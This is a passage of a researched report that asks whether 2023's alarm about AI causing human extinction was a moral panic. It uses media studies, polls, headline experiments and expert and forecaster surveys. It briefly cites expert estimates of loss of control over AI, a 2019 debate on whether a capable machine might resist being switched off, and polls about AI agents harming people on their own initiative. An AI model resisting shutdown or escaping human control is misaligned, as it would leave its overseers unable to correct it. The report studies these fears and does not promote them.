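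| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and bias | 32.9% | 16.0% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety, including abuse and violent material | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 1.7% |

Existential risk appeared in about one in fourteen of the articles that reported harm. These roughly 1,180 articles made up 2.8 per cent of all the AI articles in the sample.

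The true share may be even lower than 7.2 per cent. In the check against the hand-sorted effects, GPT-4o found 95 per cent of the existential ones, but a quarter of those it labelled existential belonged in other categories. If it made the same errors across the articles, the true share would be about 5.7 per cent. The prompt that Allaham and colleagues printed also defines existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because someone pasted in the wrong definition. The model seems to have relied on the category's name, since it did fairly well in the check.

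The ranking is less informative than it looks because the table omits six other categories, most of which the model sorted badly. In the hand-sorted sample, existential risk came eighth out of twelve, behind categories such as technical failures and poor governance.

The study could understate alarm in other ways too. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because many were behind paywalls. They counted advice on building biological weapons under content safety, so catastrophic risk in the broader sense was somewhat more common than the figure in the existential row. The biggest limitation is that they combined nearly three years of coverage, so the share in May and June 2023 could have been much higher than the 7 per cent average.

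Critics who remember a flood of articles about existential risk may be remembering the number of articles rather than their share of coverage. If 2.8 per cent of the articles counted by Ryazanov and colleagues had been about existential risk both before and after ChatGPT, the number would still have risen from about 4 a month to about 24. A regular reader would have noticed the increase.

Changing the categories can change the apparent result. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a second paper by Allaham and colleagues, examined news from six countries and sorted the harms using a list of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Among articles in the United States that reported harm, 37.3 per cent mentioned socioeconomic or environmental damage, 31.1 per cent mentioned malicious use, and a fifth mentioned failures of AI safety. The safety category includes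 ordinary unreliability, such as a chatbot with guardrails that are easy to break, as well as catastrophe, so its figure does not show how much coverage was about catastrophe alone.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, applied the same list to the Wall Street Journal. Software sorted the newspaper's articles into 18 recurring topics, and Shen matched the most typical words of the relevant topics to the list. None matched the category for AI safety failures, although Shen's sample includes the headline "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". This method can miss a subject that appears in small amounts across many topics, so the result does not mean that the Journal ignored AI safety.

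### The missing series

To test the attention bubble reading, researchers need monthly counts of articles about AI and extinction from 2022 to 2026, and of all articles published. No published study appears to provide both, although Hertie School's *Understanding the impact of narratives about generative AI* describes an October 2024 call for more empirical research on what people say about AI. Without these counts, nobody can give a reliable figure for the peak of extinction coverage or say how far it has fallen since.

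On 8 June 2023, close to the peak in attention, Nerlich searched the news database Nexis for articles containing "existential risk" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence" (*Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, 2023). She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. Interest had clearly begun to rise around 2017, well before ChatGPT. Her search would have missed articles that used only the word "extinction" and picked up some in which the existential risk was climate change.

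*How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea*, an article by two scholars in The Conversation, provides a longer series. It searched three leading American newspapers from 1980 to 2023 for "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" and excluded articles about religion and entertainment. That left 9,380 articles that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. In 2023, for the first time, more of them mentioned AI than nuclear war. This was a remarkable change, since AI had been almost absent until 2015, but climate change had already overtaken nuclear war decades earlier. The series ends in December 2023, too early to show any later collapse.

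In Shen's figures, articles with at least one word about AI and one about risk rose from 0.31 per cent of everything the Wall Street Journal published in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, with an especially sharp increase after 2022. This is evidence against a general collapse of interest in AI and its risks.

Shen's total is a poor measure of fear, however, because an article about a bank could qualify by mentioning its new chatbot and the risk of higher interest rates. Shen read the 20 most typical articles in each of the 18 topics and discarded four topics in which hardly any were about harm from AI (7 of 80 altogether). A topic could stay in with as few as 5 such articles out of 20. Coverage of extinction could have fallen by 90 per cent after 2023 without changing the total much.

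### Agreement between newspapers

Goode and Ben-Yehuda expect consensus in a moral panic. If newspapers had reached one, their coverage should have become more alike. They showed some agreement about priorities, with societal risks ranking first and legal risks second in all six world regions that Allaham and colleagues studied. But both categories are broad, and neither is about extinction.

Coverage still differed by outlets' political leaning. Existential risk appeared in 9.1 per cent of articles on AI harms from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 per cent of those from left-leaning ones. Outlets with the least political bias reported less on nearly every kind of risk. In the United States, right-leaning outlets warned of the government misusing AI to push a leftist agenda, while left-leaning ones worried about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories.

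Results from the anxiety index are also mixed. Regional newspapers started out calmer than national ones, caught up after ChatGPT's launch and overtook them in February 2023. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed for a few months and then widened. None of these researchers measured how much individual newspapers differed from one another each month, which would be the proper test of convergence. The available evidence doesn't suggest that the press settled on a single view, least of all the view that AI would kill everyone.

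### Events and earlier coverage

Some coverage followed events. Shen found that the largest peaks in a group of articles labelled "misinformation" mostly coincided with government action, such as American executive orders and the passage of the European Union's AI Act, or with companies' promises about safety. The label is misleading for these peaks, which were mainly about policy.

Newspapers may still have been reacting to each other's coverage, since Vasterman's news waves also begin with an event. The test is whether articles in the following weeks report new developments. Governments also respond to the news, so a law that prompts a hundred articles may be partly a result of earlier ones.

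Many of the events in Nerlich's history involved people talking about AI rather than advances in the technology. In 2012 British newspapers covered a new Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, which some tabloids said was for "Terminator studies". In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists published a warning prompted by the film *Transcendence*. Technical progress also made news, such as when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go in 2017. The events of 2023 were a similar mixture of new models and open letters.

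Newspapers that had written little about AI increased their coverage most. The Münchner Merkur, a regional paper in Munich, published almost 38 times as many AI headlines in the six months after ChatGPT's launch as in the six months before. Its editors may have been copying other newspapers, or they may have noticed that their own readers were using ChatGPT. Telling these apart would require checking what prompted each article. None of these studies did that for the extinction stories of 2023, so it isn't known how much of that coverage was prompted by other coverage.

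## What the public thought: surveys and experiments

A count of alarming articles shows little about how alarmed people were, because readers can ignore what newspapers print. Pollsters and researchers have asked people about AI repeatedly since early 2023. Many said they were worried about extinction, but most of them did not treat it as urgent.

### A test in the Netherlands

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam ran the most direct test of the panic reading. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (2025), they followed a panel of Dutch adults through 2023 and compared their survey answers with the news they were likely to have seen. If moral panic theory applied to ChatGPT, coverage of the chatbot should have grown, and both journalists and the public should have come to expect it to have a larger and more harmful effect on society. People who read more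 of the gloomy coverage should also have become gloomier.

To study news coverage, the researchers collected 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT that eleven Dutch news organisations published in print or online between January and October 2023. Software translated every sentence that named ChatGPT into English and rated it positive, neutral or negative towards the chatbot. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of a person who checked 100 sentences. The researchers had more difficulty measuring how important journalists thought ChatGPT was. One of the two measures counted strong and weak words, on the theory that writers use strong words about powerful things.

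The analysis of public opinion used answers from 1,212 people at the beginning of the year, 750 of whom were still taking part in the autumn. Those who had heard of ChatGPT said how much they thought it would affect society, and whether for better or worse.

| | Jan–Feb 2023 | Mar–Apr 2023 | Jul–Aug 2023 | Sep–Oct 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Size of effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
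| Kind of effect (1 = worse, 7 = better) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

Coverage rose and then fell, with a slight decline over the ten months as a whole. Its overall tone changed little, though the share of negative sentences fell and the share of neutral ones rose. Dubèl and colleagues report that, over time, people came to expect AI to have a slightly smaller and slightly better effect. They concluded that neither the news nor public opinion showed any sign of a moral panic.

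The averages in the table are a little less reassuring than the reported trends. Those trends come from a statistical model that predicts each answer from the same person's previous one, so they depend heavily on what happened between the first two rounds of questions. By March and April, around the time of GPT-4 and the pause letter, people expected ChatGPT to have a larger and worse effect than they had in the winter. After that, the expected size hardly changed, and opinions of the effect recovered. The dip in opinion was a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and some of it may have come from people who had only just heard of ChatGPT and whose answers were newly included in the average. Concern would also rise and fall in a panic, but by much more.

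To estimate each person's exposure, Dubèl and colleagues multiplied the number of days a week the person used a news outlet by the number of articles about ChatGPT it had published in the previous four weeks, and then by the average tone of those articles. Someone who read a newspaper five days a week, when it had printed ten such articles with an average tone of −0.2, would score 5 × 10 × (−0.2), or −10, for that newspaper. The researchers then added up each person's scores for all outlets.

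People learned about ChatGPT from the news. Those with low exposure had about a 45 per cent chance of discovering it between one round and the next, compared with 54 per cent for those with high exposure. But the tone of the news had no detectable effect on whether they thought ChatGPT would make society worse. The estimated effect of negative news was −0.01 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), and the margin of error makes an effect much beyond −0.09 unlikely, so any effect this method could detect was small.

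However, the method compares people who read different things, so it cannot detect a change of mood that reached everybody at once through television, social media or conversation. The researchers also asked about reading habits only at the start, and they could not know which articles anyone had opened. They point out that because they found no panic, they could not test whether the media drive panic when it occurs.

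Dubèl and colleagues offer several explanations for why there was no panic. Earlier panics tended to be about vulnerable groups, especially children, whereas ChatGPT seemed more likely to affect highly skilled workers. Journalists and governments may also have learned to respond to new technology more calmly. Finally, the panic may not have happened yet, because few children were using chatbots in 2023.

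For the larger argument about 2023, the study's main weakness is that it covers only one country and one chatbot. A person could expect ChatGPT to improve society while fearing that a much more powerful successor might destroy it. The study also began after ChatGPT's launch, when more than half of the participants had already heard of it, so it could not record their first reactions.

### Concern about extinction since April 2023

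YouGov, a British polling company, has asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) first put the question to 20,810 adults on 3 April, less than two weeks after the date of the pause letter. It ran a smaller poll a few days later to check the result, and YouGov (2023) asked again in November. Later figures come from a survey reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* and from polls by YouGov (2025) in March and YouGov (2025) in June.

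| Date | Americans asked | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |

Some of these changes could be sampling error. A YouGov poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of 4 percentage points after adjusting for weighting, which makes a sample resemble the population. The margin for the difference between two such polls is about 5.7 points, because both contain error. The rise from 37 to 43 per cent in the first half of 2025 is only just larger than that. The fall from 46 to 36 per cent is much too large to be explained by sampling error, because the April 2023 poll was so big that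 it added very little. The fall from 46 to 43 per cent during 2023 may or may not have been real.

Concern fell by about a fifth in the twenty months after the pause letter, then regained most of that loss within seven months. This fits poorly with the volatility criterion, under which a moral panic subsides quickly. Goode and Ben-Yehuda allow for an issue that comes back later, but here most of the concern persisted throughout, and more than a third of Americans still said they were worried at the lowest point.

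The newest figures suggest that concern has risen further, but only among liberals. In 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the share was 61 per cent among liberals and 44 per cent among conservatives. Unless concern among moderates had fallen considerably, the national figure was higher than in 2023.

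This split is hard to explain with the simplest version of warranted updating. Liberals and conservatives had access to the same evidence about AI and initially gave almost the same answers, yet only liberals changed theirs. Liberals may have paid more attention to the evidence or trusted the companies less. People on each side may also have followed the politicians and commentators they already agreed with, which would be closer to a cascade.

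The American series has no figure from before ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether concern surged in 2023 or was already there, but a British series can. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports how many people in Britain included robots or AI when they chose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share was 5 per cent in 2016, 7 per cent in February 2022 and 17 per cent by the middle of 2023. No other cause on the list gained between February 2022 and the middle of 2023. These results clearly meet the first of the five criteria for a moral panic, a rise in concern.

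Yet the proportion of Britons who thought extinction likely in their lifetime stayed at roughly one in ten. As a possible cause, AI still ranked far behind nuclear war (chosen by 55 per cent), climate change (38 per cent) and pandemics (29 per cent). Some people had apparently changed their minds about what might cause extinction without thinking it more likely. The title of a September 2026 YouGov article, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, suggests that concern had not faded in Britain either.

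All these polls use a fresh sample each time, so they do not show how many individuals changed their minds, or in which direction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, uses a design better suited to this, interviewing many of the same people repeatedly. It surveyed 1,320 Americans about AI in the summer of 2026 and had interviewed 1,241 of them earlier in the year. A similar panel started in 2022 would have been very useful. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-running, comparable data on opinions of AI are rare.

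### How the wording changes the answer

It is hard to know what people mean when they tell YouGov they are concerned. They might think extinction is likely, or very unlikely but so terrible that it worries them anyway. Some may just be agreeing that it would be bad.

In the second April 2023 poll, YouGov also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, and AI came fifth of the nine. Two-thirds of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and just over half about a pandemic or climate change. But 37 per cent were also concerned about an asteroid, and 25 per cent about an alien invasion. If a quarter of the public say they are concerned about aliens, people evidently don't have to be very afraid to call themselves "somewhat concerned".

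People's answers were not very consistent either. Before the poll mentioned any cause, 43 per cent said they were concerned about the end of the human race, but 66 per cent then said they were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. Anyone who worries about nuclear extinction ought to worry about extinction, so naming a cause must have made some people more worried, or at least more willing to say so. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of treating a specific event as more likely than a general one that includes it.

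The order of the questions seems to have mattered less. The original poll first asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and quoted the pause letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that this had frightened people into their answers. YouGov removed both from the start of the second poll and first asked whether AI could end humanity, which 10 per cent called impossible. The result was again 46 per cent. The changes may have cancelled each other out, since the second poll also listed eight other ways for everyone to die, which may have been frightening too.

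Polls in 2026 used many different wordings, and the share of the public who saw AI as a threat to human survival ranged from about a quarter to almost three-quarters. At the low end, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The poll was conducted in late May and early June for The Argument, an American online magazine. At the high end, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73 per cent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

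Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 4 per cent could truthfully say no to the first question and yes to the second. Part of the gap may also reflect a real change in opinion over the summer, because the Quinnipiac poll followed a round of warnings about rogue AI agents. Separating the two causes would require asking both questions in the same poll.

Press coverage made the results look even more varied. According to Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, a Politico poll on the odds of AI causing extinction produced a figure of 63 per cent. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented the number as a measure of fear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently describing the same poll, reported that about two-thirds of respondents "warn of moderate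 risk", which is a much milder reaction than fear. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* is more definite in its headline than in its text, which says that AI will surpass ordinary people and "maybe even one day destroy us all".

Replacing "AI" with a vaguer word did not reduce concern much. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, a share close to the usual figures for AI. Some answers about AI may therefore reflect a general distrust of technology, although people asked about dangerous technology in the 2020s may well think of AI first.

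### Worry, fear and priorities

Asking people how they feel about AI gives a calmer picture than asking what concerns them. In March 2025, YouGov let Americans choose any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI. The most common choice was "cautious", at 54 per cent, while 22 per cent chose "scared". When YouGov (2026) repeated the question in the spring, the figures were 54 and 23 per cent. The share who felt scared barely changed over this period, even though the share who expected AI to have a very negative effect on society rose from 17 to 24 per cent.

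The two kinds of answer also vary with age in opposite directions. In April 2023, 60 per cent of adults under 30 said they were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 per cent of those over 65. In the 2025 poll, 15 per cent of the under-30s said that advances in AI scared them, compared with 26 per cent of the over-65s. Young people may be more willing to consider an extreme outcome and still find the technology less frightening in daily life.

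People with more experience of AI were more worried about extinction, whereas Grady and Castro's account of tech panics would lead one to expect them to be less worried. In April 2023, 63 per cent of those who used AI tools fairly often were concerned, against 37 per cent of those who never did. By late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, concern was 36 per cent overall but 49 per cent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Younger people use AI more, which probably explains some of this, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a panic based on unfamiliarity.

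Americans have consistently worried more about other harms from AI than about extinction. In March 2025, 85 per cent were concerned about misleading fake video and audio, 83 per cent about privacy and 77 per cent about jobs. Of the fifteen harms listed, the reinforcement of social biases worried the fewest people, at 64 per cent. In a separate question, 37 per cent were concerned about extinction. In Britain in 2023, 17 per cent of people said their first thoughts about AI were of an apocalypse, while 52 per cent thought first of everyday matters such as its effect on jobs and society.

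Jobs have remained the more common fear. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71 per cent of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Quinnipiac University (2026) found almost the same figure, 70 per cent, in a poll published in March.

The gap between belief and priority was widest in The Argument's poll. Although 27 per cent of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, only 6 per cent named AI as one of the two issues that mattered most to them. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. So about one in thirteen of those who expected extinction named AI, compared with about one in eighteen of the other voters. Expecting extinction seems to have had very little influence on which issues mattered most to voters, though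 the published percentages are rounded, so the true difference could be larger or zero.

A person who really believed that AI would probably kill everyone would have a strong reason to rank it above the cost of living. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argued that the danger remains theoretical for people who haven't seen it affect their own lives, and that opinion could change quickly in a crisis. Jain compared AI to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. Some voters may also think extinction is far off, or doubt that a politician could prevent it. Others probably gave an answer they had hardly thought about.

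Whichever explanation is right, it counts against describing the public as panicking, because panic dominates a person's thoughts and most of these voters apparently thought about AI rather little.

### Experiments with headlines

Polls cannot show whether news coverage causes concern, because worried people may seek out worrying news. Researchers can avoid this problem by running experiments in which they randomly assign what people read. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They preregistered all three, recording their plans before collecting the data so that they could not choose the most convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then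 answered questions about their concerns.

The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risk. This fits all four readings of 2023, since a warning can change minds whether or not it is justified. The result differs from the Dutch one, but the two studies measured different things. Participants in the experiments read headlines about catastrophe shortly before answering, whereas the Dutch newspaper readers saw all kinds of articles about ChatGPT over several weeks and may have skipped most of them. A warning can have an immediate effect that wears off before people are surveyed, or that ordinary reading doesn't produce because it contains too few warnings.

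Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. They found that people who had read about catastrophe were just as worried about immediate harms as before. Whatever they read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

The experiments were large enough to make this finding fairly convincing. If participants were divided evenly between the three experiments and the three kinds of headline, each group had about 1,200 people, and a difference of more than about 4 percentage points between two groups would rarely arise by chance. A distraction effect of one or two points could have gone undetected in any one experiment, though less easily in all three.

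The result counts against one version of the distraction argument, which concerns what individuals worry about. A person can add a new worry without giving up an old one, but the limits on attention that Hilgartner and Bosk describe also apply to newspapers and parliaments, and an experiment on individual readers cannot test those institutional limits. Luccioni and LaCroix could therefore accept the study's findings and still argue that talk of extinction had diverted politicians.

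YouGov's second April 2023 poll included a small experiment on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Each respondent saw one of three wordings, chosen at random. A plain question produced 57 per cent support. A version that mentioned the thousand technology leaders who had signed the letter, and their fears, produced 61 per cent, and one that also quoted their critics produced 60. With only about 330 people per version, these differences could easily be due to chance. The similar results suggest that most of the support did not depend on being told about famous signatories. Support for the same wording had been higher, at 69 per cent, in the large poll just after the letter came out, so some of the initial enthusiasm may have faded within days.

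### Hostility, consensus and proportion

A moral panic also needs a folk devil, and by 2026 many Americans had a low opinion of the people who run AI companies. In the September poll by Quinnipiac University, 74 per cent had little or no trust in them, including 45 per cent who had none. When asked to choose, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so by themselves. This is some evidence of hostility towards humans rather than machines. But distrust is milder than treating company leaders as enemies of society, and there is no comparable figure for 2023 to show whether the distrust began with the surge.

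The evidence for consensus depends on which belief is being measured. YouGov's polls on extinction between 2023 and mid-2025 never showed a majority saying they were concerned, although Goode and Ben-Yehuda require only that a sizeable part of society share the belief. By September 2026 the parties were far apart, with 53 per cent of Democrats calling the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

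People agreed much more about precautions than about whether AI would cause serious harm. Quinnipiac found that 91 per cent of Americans thought it important for the country to set limits on AI systems, and that 86 per cent would make companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

Polls show what people wanted done about AI risk, but they can't establish on their own whether the concern was disproportionate, because they don't measure the danger. Nearly three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned about human survival, but only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 per cent preferred that they slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but wanted to slow development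 rather than stop it. In Britain in 2023, 64 per cent of people wanted the government to have contingency plans for dangerous AI, up 20 points from the year before, and 62 per cent wanted plans for meteorites.

The September 2026 warnings do not seem to have changed people's everyday opinion of AI much either. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55 per cent of Americans had told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. In September the figure was 53 per cent. The earlier rise came in a year when people were also becoming more worried about their jobs.

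## What experts and forecasters believed before and after

Most polls asking Americans about AI and extinction were conducted after ChatGPT's release, but surveys of AI researchers go back further. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers in the summer of 2022 and asked mostly the same questions again in October 2023. Respondents to the second survey expected human-level AI much sooner, but their typical estimate of extinction risk was the same.

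### Researchers in 2022 and 2023

For the first of these surveys, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. For the second, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also wrote to authors from four more conferences and journals, reached 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for taking part.

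In both years the researchers asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10 per cent chance within 15 years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and noted the year when the average reached 50 per cent. They first reported 2059 for the 2022 survey, then changed it to 2060 after small corrections to the code and data. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published both sets of results in a peer-reviewed paper in 2025, under the same title as the preprint.

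| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every job | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance that human-level AI turns out "extremely bad": median | 5% | 5% |
| The same: mean | 14% | 9% |
| Share of researchers who put that chance at 10% or more | 48% | 38% |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or similar: median (mean) | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
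| Chance that loss of control over AI does so: median (mean) | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |

In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved by only one year between the first survey in 2016 and the 2022 survey. It then came 13 years closer by the next survey, little more than a year later. Forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 survey and the next one, 21 moved closer and 11 moved further away, for an average change of one year. The new date for machines that can do every task was not unusually early. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported a poll of experts from 2012 and 2013, in which the median respondent saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050.

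Estimates of extinction risk barely changed. The mean answer to the first extinction question rose by half a percentage point, with a margin of error of nearly 4 points because only 149 people answered it in 2022. The surveys could therefore have missed a small rise, but not a doubling. The mean estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome fell because fewer people gave high numbers.

Researchers' attitudes changed more before ChatGPT's release than after it. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in 2022, then to 70 per cent in 2023. Their median estimate of the chance of an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2022. This supports the Center for AI Safety's claim that many experts were worried before they said so publicly. In 2022, a year before the extinction statement, nearly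 half of respondents privately put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more.

In 2023, 55 per cent of the researchers said that concerns about AI's future risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research, compared with 59 per cent the year before. A researcher can believe this and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, if they think the public is afraid of the wrong things.

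### Earlier dates and a steady risk

ChatGPT and GPT-4 were evidence about how fast AI was improving, but much weaker evidence about whether a machine far more capable than either would turn out well for humanity. Someone who updated on this evidence would therefore expect such a machine a good deal sooner and change their risk estimate only a little. Panic usually makes every part of a danger look worse, so frightened researchers would probably have both expected it sooner and raised their risk estimates. The results of the two surveys fit warranted updating better than panic.

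Respondents could also come to see the risk as more urgent without changing their answer to the question about human-level AI, because they had to assume that such AI would exist one day. The imaginary researcher who raised her estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2045 from 20 to 33 per cent had good reason to worry more about the next few decades. But she still thought such AI had a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe, so she would have given AI Impacts the same answer both times.

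The surveys are less useful for ruling out hype, since people excited about a technology also expect it sooner. But hype would probably have led researchers to expect more benefits too, and the mean chance they gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 24 to 23 per cent.

The researchers may have updated too little. If human-level AI comes sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it, which is a reason to raise the estimated probability of disaster. Medians can also hide small changes, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10. Like most of the public polls, the surveys mostly reached different people each time, so they do not show how individuals changed their minds.

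### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both became much more worried and explained why. In interviews in spring 2023, Hinton said he had been trying to make computers learn as brains do, using little energy, and had come to think that digital machines might learn better than brains. He said that thousands of copies of a model can each study different material and then pool what they have learned, whereas people teach one another slowly. A large language model also knew far more than any one person, despite having perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain. He was also impressed that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny.

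Hardly any of this was new in 2023. Google had announced PaLM in April 2022, months before ChatGPT, and engineers had been training copies of neural networks in parallel for about a decade. Hinton had already known most of the facts and now drew a different conclusion from them. That can be reasonable, because even experts don't notice everything that follows from what they know. But his departure from Google was news in May 2023 mainly because he went public then, and it wasn't a sign that someone had just discovered a new danger.

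Bengio's main reason was more recent. He told a United States Senate hearing in July 2023 that he and others had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. The abilities of systems such as ChatGPT had changed his mind. In 2019 he had debated online with Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun whether a capable machine might resist being switched off, and that argument became urgent for him when he stopped thinking there was plenty of time.

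LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was not persuaded by the same chatbots. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that he puts the existential risk from AI at effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent. Its survey found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. That may explain part of the disagreement, but it cannot explain LeCun's position, because he had debated those ideas for years.

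### The forecasting tournament

People who are good at building AI are not necessarily good at predicting its future. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought experts together with "superforecasters", people who had proved unusually accurate at predicting events a few months or years ahead. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending just before ChatGPT appeared.

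The groups disagreed sharply about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent and the median AI expert at 3 per cent, according to Grace and colleagues' summary of the results. The expert figure is uncertain because few AI experts took part, and the true median for such experts could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 10 per cent.

The participants discussed their forecasts for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. People who trust each other's judgement and share all their evidence ought to come closer to agreement. These participants evidently gave the other side's judgement little weight, so their disagreement probably came more from different starting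 assumptions than from facts that one side lacked.

By 2025 the organisers could check forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
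|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts made the four results more probable than the superforecasters' forecasts did. The ratio would be about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but it is much smaller because faster progress in language models helped with all four. In 2022 the people who worried more about AI also predicted its pace of improvement more accurately, though they still underestimated it.

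However, the experts may simply have expected rapid change in every field. Climate experts were more optimistic about green technology than the superforecasters, and less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and most individuals did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

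The correlations between accuracy on the short-term questions and views of the long-term risks were all close to zero. The tournament therefore gives a reason to trust the AI experts more than the superforecasters on the speed of progress, but hardly any reason to prefer the experts' risk estimate of 3 per cent to the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

### Forecasts since GPT-4

Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, shows a larger shift than the surveys do. Its median forecast for the arrival of general AI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. Two readings are too few to show how much of the change followed GPT-4's release in March 2023. Some of the movement came earlier. Metaculus users brought forward their date for a weaker form of general AI by several years in the spring of 2022, after Google announced PaLM and DeepMind announced Gato, a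 single system that could both chat and control a robot arm. This was before ChatGPT existed, when newspapers were paying little attention.

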